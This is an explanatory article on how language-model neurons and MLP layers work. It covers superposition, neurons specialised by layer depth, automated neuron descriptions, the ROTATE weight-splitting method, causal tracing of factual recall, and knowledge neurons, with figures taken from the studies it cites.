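$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

Suppose a model assigns a random direction to each of a million features, and the stream is the sum of the directions of the features present. One can check for a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with its direction. The result is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, plus an error of about 1/64 from each of the other features present. The errors are positive as often as negative, so *k* of them add up to only about √*k*/64.

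With 40 active features, the error is about 0.1. If each of the million features had its own neuron, which counted the feature as present whenever the dot product exceeded 0.5, the neurons would together produce about one false alarm every five inputs. With 400 active features, the error is about 0.3 and tens of thousands of absent features would pass the threshold on every input, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

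*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied whether training produces this arrangement. Its basic model compresses *n* features into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The smallest possible case has two features and one hidden dimension. Let *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. If only the first feature is present, *x* = (1, 0), so *h* = 1 and the output is ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0), which is correct. If only the second is present, *h* = −1 and the output is (0, 1), also correct. But if both are present, they cancel and the output is (0, 0). If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, sharing the dimension causes an error on one input in 10,000, whereas reserving it for the first feature would lose the second on one input in 100.

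Trained toy models behave much like this. The most common and important features get their own dimensions, while rarer ones share, according to Gurnee and colleagues' summary of the results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all features equally important, also describes a regime in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that interference between features grows as compression increases. In one of the 2022 models, polysemantic neurons formed alongside neurons with a single meaning, as happens in real networks. The 2022 paper describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but calls the geometry and learning dynamics "much more uncertain".

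The compound-word neurons are some of the best evidence from real language models. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", though each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Because these other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase observed. Phrases are well suited to sharing neurons this way because there are vastly more possible two-token phrases than neurons, but only one can end at each position, so they never interfere by occurring together.

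There is also indirect evidence that early layers detect phrases in superposition. An idealised construction for doing this needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

Researchers can still only infer how many features a real model has and how it arranges them, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features to count or test for sparseness. Needing several neurons to detect something doesn't prove superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom three neurons with only one meaning each ("living", "female" and "plays soccer") could detect together.

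The dead neurons in OPT are hard to reconcile with the theory that early layers have too many phrases to represent, since over 70% of the neurons in some of these layers go unused. Voita and colleagues argue nearly the opposite of Gurnee and colleagues. They say early patterns are few enough for a large model to dedicate neurons to some of them. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the largest OPT model is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the probing study. It may also matter that there are far fewer single tokens than phrases. And some neurons may have died by accident when the model could have used them, because a ReLU neuron that is never active receives no training signal.

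### Middle layers: topics and contexts

Superposition is efficient, but Gurnee and colleagues guessed in 2023 that a feature would still get its own neuron if it described the context of a whole passage, such as its language. Such a feature affects the prediction of nearly every token, so interference with it would do a lot of harm. Their probes did find neurons of this kind, mostly in the middle layers. One was active almost only on French text. Another was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, which suggests that these neurons help to disambiguate tokens.

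Setting the French neuron's activation to zero made the model's predictions worse on French text and barely affected its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss (the prediction error) on French by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model may use more neurons to process French, or other parts of it may compensate.

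The universal neurons in GPT-2 include similar ones, for medical abstracts and for places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. In the probing study, some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while others seemed to split into more specific features. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet.

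It is very hard to show that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and it might respond to something too rare for anyone to have noticed.

### Late layers: predictions and confidence

In early layers, the residual stream says little about the eventual prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B and found that after the first layer, the top token was one of the ten commonest tokens over 75% of the time. The same was true of only about a third of final predictions. Almost 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer. (Some of this may be due to the lens. Training pushes it to match the final output, and a lens with little information does best by guessing common tokens.)

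From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons directly promote a recognisable set of tokens. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues projected every neuron's value vector onto the vocabulary and computed the kurtosis of the resulting scores. Kurtosis measures how far a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{average of}\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

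where *μ* is the mean of the scores and *σ* their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If one token in a thousand has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 995. A neuron with high kurtosis therefore has a strong effect on a few tokens and little effect on the others. If the extreme scores are positive, it is a prediction neuron, and if they are negative, it is a suppression neuron.

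Prediction neurons became more common with depth until the very end of the model, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. This pattern appeared in all five copies and, for the most part, in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It refines Geva and colleagues' finding that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and it fits the exception they noted in the last few layers.

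Surprisingly, suppression neurons are most active when the token they suppress is the correct next token. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated probability than any one of them could.

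Another kind of late neuron adjusts confidence without favouring any token. In the medium GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron whose value vector was among the longest in the model but had almost no effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalised large weights, and a neuron in the last MLP layer can influence only the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how these "entropy neurons" work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost nothing, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions, which makes the stream vector longer. The final normalisation step then divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks every logit.

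Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. The first token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, first letting the divisor change and then holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much, and in some cases most, of the effect on the loss. Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B also contain neurons of this kind. Ordinary vocabulary projection leaves out the final rescaling, so it would miss them.

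Entropy neurons seem to limit the model's confidence as a hedge against mistakes. When GPT-2 small reads a passage that repeats itself, it becomes very confident about what comes next. Capping one entropy neuron's activation at its average on the first reading made the model even more confident, reducing the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but makes confident mistakes less severe.

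Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to how common the token is. One such neuron, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, lowers the model's confidence by moving its prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. It does this by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them even more often than their frequency warrants.

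Some neurons mainly affect attention. Attention heads often direct all their attention to the first token of the text. That token's value vector is tiny, so this effectively switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium that makes a head in the next layer attend more to the first token. When they removed the neuron's contribution, the head's output grew.

### Automated description

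GPT-2 medium has nearly 100,000 neurons, too many for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has about 307,000. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and keep the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.
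2. Show these passages to GPT-4, with the activation on each token, and ask it for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and ask it to simulate the neuron by predicting its activation on each token.
4. Score the description by how well the simulated activations match the real ones.

Suppose the description is "years in the 1800s" and the text is "born in 1832 in Ohio". The simulation will predict a high activation on "1832" and zero elsewhere. If the neuron is also active on "Ohio", the prediction matches less well and the score falls.

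OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" on this test and that even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those of humans. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

A description with a high score may still be unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the highest-confidence descriptions in two ways. It checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted its description, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept described. Even these descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

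Choi, Huang and colleagues improved the method in 2024 and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a model to write descriptions, generated several candidates for each neuron, and used a simulator to choose among them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that the results surpassed human descriptions on automated measures. But those measures score descriptions on the same kind of prediction that the method uses to select them, so this doesn't show that the descriptions are complete.

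More recent work also uses information about what the neuron writes. Avrahamy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that descriptions based on both activating text and vocabulary projections are better than those based on either alone. Many researchers have also turned from neurons to features learned by a separate network, which are often easier to describe. But Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues point out in *Circuit Insights* (2025) that all these methods still depend on the choice of text, the prompt and the model that writes the description, which is itself a black box. When the pattern isn't obvious from the activations, that model often produces vague descriptions such as "variety of words on variety of topics".

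### How the strongest examples mislead

Most of these methods start from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron can falsely appear to have one simple meaning because its few strongest examples happen to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in a 2021 paper on BERT, an earlier language model.

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly may show only a tiny part of what it responds to. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, for example, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the early Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 passages would conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German, and would miss "prime factors", "International Coven" and everything else that activates it.

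Using more text doesn't solve this problem, since a larger sample contains more rare inputs that could fill the top 20. Looking at activations of every strength, or at the average activation for each token, helps more. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations by token for neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports, they found that most responded to anything connected with the sport, while the "hockey player" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

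Good statistics can mislead in the same way if the comparison texts are too easy to tell apart from the target. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random other tokens with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95. But less than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were so rare in the comparison sample that they hardly affected the score.

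### Splitting a neuron's weights

Neurons can also be described from their weights, which avoids depending on a sample of text. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions that are each easier to interpret. It builds on the link between kurtosis and meaning. Among neurons in Llama 2 7B that other researchers had identified as encoding a single concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Avrahamy and colleagues hope that a polysemantic neuron with low kurtosis is a mixture of directions with high kurtosis.

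Starting from a weight vector *w*, ROTATE searches for a new direction *v* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

Here *U* is the output matrix, so *vU* is the vocabulary projection of *v*. The first term rewards projections in which a few tokens stand out, the second penalises directions that are far from the original weights, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Despite the name ROTATE, *v* is a reflection of *w*, so the two have the same length. Once the search has found a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Without the masking, nearly every search finds the same direction. The method runs no text through the model, and splitting all the neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about seven hours on one GPU.

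Gated neurons can have positive or negative activations. For example, one in the 18th layer of Gemma 2 2B has a positive activation on code and text about plus and minus signs, and a negative activation on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found separate directions for "negative" and "until" in this neuron's gate weights. It also found directions in the neuron's value vector that promote words such as "positive" when the activation is positive, and "until" and "waiting" when the activation is negative.

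To test whether the directions match the neuron's behaviour, the researchers had a language model describe each one. They then used another prompt to generate 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A direction counted as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. The researchers compared the directions with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each neuron, they took the dictionary features closest to its weights. The table gives the share of directions that passed.

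| | Llama 3.1, layer 18 | Llama 3.1, layer 22 | Gemma 2, layer 4 | Gemma 2, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, same description method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder, existing descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE's scores of 0.46 to 0.71 are clearly better than the autoencoders' 0.33 to 0.49, though more than half of ROTATE's directions in Gemma still failed. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, which were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up neurons. ROTATE finds its directions without any text, but the descriptions in this test were based on both activating examples and vocabulary projections.

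The direct interventions are more convincing. Removing the direction that best matched an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input to nearly zero, while removing a different direction left it almost unchanged. The interventions matter because the tokens that stand out in a direction are mostly not ones that the neuron as a whole promotes. In a sample from Gemma, their median rank in the neuron's own projection was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to that of randomly chosen tokens. The projections alone would therefore be poor evidence that the neuron is related to those tokens.

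ROTATE also produced better descriptions of whole neurons by combining the descriptions of their directions. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a text activated the neuron. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions beat those of Choi and colleagues in 63–69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, ROTATE did about as well as a simpler method that combines top examples with vocabulary projections. This is what you'd expect if top examples describe a neuron's strongest activations well and the rest of its behaviour badly.

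ROTATE works less well in the early layers of Llama. Faithfulness was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, compared with 0.71 in layer 18. In a separate test, a judge chose which of five descriptions matched an activating text. The judge was right 41% of the time in layer 4, 36% in layer 8 and 55% in layer 18, compared with 20% expected by chance. Gemma's faithfulness varied little with depth. Gemma uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens, so a vocabulary projection makes more sense in its early layers.

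The method also looks only for directions that align with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes neurons that track position or regulate confidence, since their function doesn't depend on any particular set of tokens.

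## What part do MLP layers play in recalling a fact?

To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model has to produce "German". That word isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the weights, and it must reach the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction. This could happen in several ways. MLP layers could look up facts about Merkel at the position of her name, and attention could then carry the relevant one to "is". Attention could instead carry only her identity to "is", and MLP layers there could look up the language. Or an attention head could use its own weights to turn "Merkel" into "German" as it moves information to "is".

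There is some evidence for all three. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises the standard account, which is closest to the first. That account began with a method for finding which activations matter for recalling a fact.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues called their method causal tracing. It is a form of the denoising described earlier, and it uses three runs of the model:

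1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens, "Angela Merkel", so that the model can no longer tell whom the prompt is about. The probability of "German" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation to its clean value, then measure how far the probability of "German" recovers.

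They repeated the third run for every layer and position, on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring activations just before the final prediction also worked, as expected, but nobody had reported the earlier site before.

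Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

The researchers also tested whether the MLP layers themselves contributed to recall. They restored the stream at the subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not have this effect. This suggests that early information about a subject becomes useful only after the middle MLP layers have processed it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to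 the stream, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

### Doubts about noise and windows

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". With 145 such pairs, the clear peak around layer 16 no longer stood out. Across their settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

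They suspect that noise puts the model in states unlike any that occurred in training. On a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, certain heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, these heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Meng and colleagues had found that other kinds of noise gave similar traces, but that can't rule out a problem with noise in general.

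Part of the gap may arise simply because noise removes more information than replacement does. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while noise destroys that too, so restoring an activation can recover more. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with replacement.

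The other doubt is that the 6.6 points are the joint effect of ten layers. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten adjacent MLP layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as those from restoring the layers one by one and adding up the effects.

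One reason is that probabilities don't add up the way logits do. Suppose that after corruption the logit for "German" is 4 below that of the only other candidate, which gives it a probability of 1.8%, and that two MLP layers can each add 2. Restoring either layer raises the probability to 11.9%, a gain of about 10 points, while restoring both raises it to 50%, a gain of about 48 points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap with logit differences as well. They suggest that restoring several layers together also keeps corrupted information from flowing through the window.

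Testing a window of layers together can even produce a peak where no single layer has a large effect. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Ten-layer windows showed two peaks, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. Testing layers one at a time showed that the second peak was only the sum of many small contributions. No single MLP layer recovered more than about 3% of the lost probability, but restoring the first attention layer together with the next eight MLP layers recovered 94%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses ten-layer windows because a single layer has too little effect.

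Even the importance of the last subject token depends on how researchers measure it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one, MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they added noise to the subject instead and measured logit difference, the middle tokens mattered more. Causal tracing is therefore decent evidence that MLP layers do something important while processing a subject, but much weaker evidence that this happens only in particular layers or at a particular token.

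### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Causal tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, but not how the answer gets to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right. They describe three steps:

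1. MLP layers, mainly early ones, enrich the last subject token with many attributes of the subject. For Merkel, these might include "German", "chancellor" and "Berlin".
2. Information about the relation, "mother tongue", reaches the final position.
3. Attention uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject token.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example of how an MLP layer could do the first step. The example works much like the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. Attention copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and an MLP layer that detects both names adds facts about Michael Jordan, such as that he plays basketball.

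To find out when information moves, Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens over several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation reached the final position before information about the subject, even when the subject came first in the sentence.

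They then projected the stream at the last subject token onto the vocabulary. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured this with the "attributes rate", the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The rate rose with depth to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Setting the early MLP outputs at the subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the rate in layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

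This is the most direct evidence that MLP layers supply the attributes, but the attributes rate counts words related to the subject, which need not be facts about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Zeroing ten layers at once may also damage the model in other ways.

For the third step, the researchers projected each attention layer's output at the final position and checked whether its top token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer on 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject token's own projection, so attention wasn't simply copying that token's most prominent attribute. Extraction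 also depended on enrichment, since giving the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%.

Attention heads may also hold some of the facts. Geva and colleagues found that, for 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head were enough to link a subject token to the answer. The relative importance of MLP and attention layers may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-style models, but found that recall in Qwen-based models depended more on attention.

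### Contributions that add up

The third step makes extraction sound like a precise query. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found something messier in Pythia 2.8B. They measured how much each component directly added to the logits, and split each attention head's contribution according to the tokens it came from. They found four kinds of contribution:

| Component | What it promotes |
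|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the subject, whatever the question |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right type, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both, with a preference for the correct answer |
| MLP layers at the final position | Many answers of the right type |

Subject heads can promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one still promotes "basketball". The relation heads and the final MLP layers, by contrast, promote a range of countries without favouring the correct one.

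The right answer gets the highest logit because both groups of components raise it. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "German" and "chancellor", and the other components add 2 to "German" and "French". "German" then has 4 and the other two have 2 each, although no component raised "German" alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. If a number gets one point for being divisible by 2 and one for being divisible by 3, and you then subtract 1.5, only multiples of 6 score above zero.

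MLP layers therefore seem to have a second role in recall. Near the subject they add facts about it, and at the final position they help establish what kind of answer fits the prompt. The analysis captures only part of what they do at the final position, because it looks at direct contributions to the logits. The set of facts was also small and written by hand, and the researchers counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens.

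A lookup that starts from the subject works in only one direction. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence would strengthen the lookup from A to B but not the one from B to A. They describe their evidence as indirect.

### Several layers, and more than one path

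In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process "Angela Merkel" before the model can answer. For each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they studied 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly.

They first find the earliest layer after which the model can stop processing the name and still answer "German". To test a layer, they copy the stream at the name's tokens after that layer into all later layers, so that those layers change nothing there. In their illustration, the earliest such layer is layer 9.

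Next they look for layers to skip. They run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English", and save the activations. Then they feed Merkel's original token vectors directly into a later layer of the first run, and give the skipped layers the activations for Gates. A jump to layer 5 is too long because it makes the model answer "English", but after a jump to layer 4 the model still answers "German". They then jump as far as they can from the output of layer 4, this time to layer 8, and continue until the name needs no more processing. The layers they land on form a minimal path.

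To find an alternative path, they repeat the search without requiring it to end by layer 9. The lengths in the table count the original token vectors as one step, and the layer numbers start from 0.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
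| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most facts thus need several layers, which fits the weak effects of single layers in causal tracing. The term "non-contiguous" fits most paths in Qwen, but about two thirds of the paths in Llama skip no layers. The redundancy is clearer, and for about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could even join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They suggest that needing several stages could help explain why editing a fact can work in layers that tracing doesn't single out.

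It is unclear whether models normally use the alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these may be remnants of training that only an intervention activates. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's representation instead of the activations for Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, though their lengths barely changed. The search tries only one jump at a time and could easily miss other paths, so the true redundancy may be greater.

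Each step in these experiments includes both attention and an MLP, so these experiments are weaker evidence about MLP layers than about layers in general. A path that ends at layer 5 shows only that the name's own position needs no more processing. "German" may not be in the stream by then, because later components at "is" could still do part of the lookup.

The results also complicate the three-step account, because the answer often depends on information that leaves the subject token's position at intermediate layers. If that token only accumulated facts for attention to read later, its final representation should be enough to produce the answer. But when the researchers supplied that representation to all later layers and used the activations for Gates in the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%.

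### When the entity arrives too late

If early MLP layers supply facts about an entity, a model that identifies the entity only in later layers should have trouble recalling those facts. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can be used to test this. Many consist of an existing language model, the "backbone", with an image encoder attached.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 such models factual questions about pictures, such as which country a glacier is in. They compared the answers with the models' answers to text questions that named the entity, and discarded any picture that the model failed to identify. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The table shows accuracy for the five models they examined more closely, with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

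| | Text | Picture | Text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

The researchers trained a probe on each layer to predict what the picture showed. In the three LLaVA models, the probes did badly until the middle-to-late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, they did well from the earliest layers. These results match the pattern of accuracy, but the two groups of models also differ in other ways, including how much they were trained on images.

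For a causal test, Venhoff and colleagues chose questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its backbone got right. They ran the backbone on the text question, saved its early MLP outputs at the entity's name, and patched them into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the missing answers on average. Patching the same outputs into random positions recovered 16%.

The comparison somewhat favours the main method. An image has no token for the entity's name, so the researchers used a score to choose the position where patching seemed most likely to produce the backbone's answer. The result still shows that the early MLP outputs carry useful information about the fact, but it is harder to establish that the model's own image representations form late. A more direct test, copying the LLaVA model's later image representations back into its earlier layers to be processed again, recovered only 13%.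 The late representations may be in a form that early layers can't use, or timing may be only part of the problem.

Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down what it sees before it answers, so that the entity's name passes through the early layers as ordinary text. If the problem is that the model identifies the entity in a picture too late, this should help more with pictures than with text, and for most of the 14 models it did. Pixtral-12B gained 12 points with pictures and 4 with text, which closed the gap between the two. LLaVA-1.5-13B closed more than half of its gap, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers note that its responses often became less structured.

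## Is a fact or an entity tied to particular neurons?

The experiments on factual recall described so far mostly intervene on whole layers, each with thousands of neurons. Perhaps only a few of those neurons matter for any one fact. Researchers have found neurons that affect particular answers and, in one model, neurons that affect what the model can recall about one person or place. The evidence that any of these neurons stores a fact is much weaker.

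### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides. Given "The capital of Ireland is" and a blank, for example, it should fill in "Dublin". The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They scored every neuron at the position of the blank with a method called integrated gradients:

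$$\text{score} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

Here *ā* is the neuron's actual activation on the prompt, and *P* is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's activation. The gradient measures how much *P* changes when the activation changes slightly. The method raises the activation from zero to *ā* in 20 steps and adds up the changes.

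Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 30% when a neuron's activation is 0, 60% when it is 1, and 61% at its actual value of 2. The gradient at 2 is close to zero, so the gradient alone would make the neuron look unimportant, but the score is 31 percentage points. As the formula is written, the integral equals the difference between the probabilities at activations 2 and 0. The score therefore estimates how far the probability would fall if you zero-ablated that neuron alone, and it has the same weaknesses as zero ablation.

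Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording of a prompt rather than the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact, almost nine on average, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the filter for each relation until the average was between two and five.

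Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Changing neurons chosen for their high activation instead had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts about different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, though two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23. Some of the neurons may therefore relate more to capitals in general than to Dublin.

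The filter assumes that different phrasings of a fact use the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by computing the share of a fact's neurons that turned up for more than one phrasing. For example, if one phrasing picks out neurons A and B, a second picks out B and C, and a third picks out D, one of the four neurons repeats, so the score is 0.25. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' cutoff with all three search methods they tried, and these facts scored 0.03 on average. The 77% depends on where the cutoff is set, but even the facts above it averaged less than 0.2.

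The low overlap does not seem to be just noise in the search methods. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found with one phrasing of a low-scoring fact, the effect hardly carried over to other phrasings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing raised the score to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity. They concluded that for most facts, these neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact.

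### The same method finds grammar neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to a rule of grammar rather than a fact. In "Carl cures those horses", the plural noun requires "those" or "these", not "that" or "this". Using 1,000 pairs of right and wrong sentences, they found one BERT neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". The method identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun.

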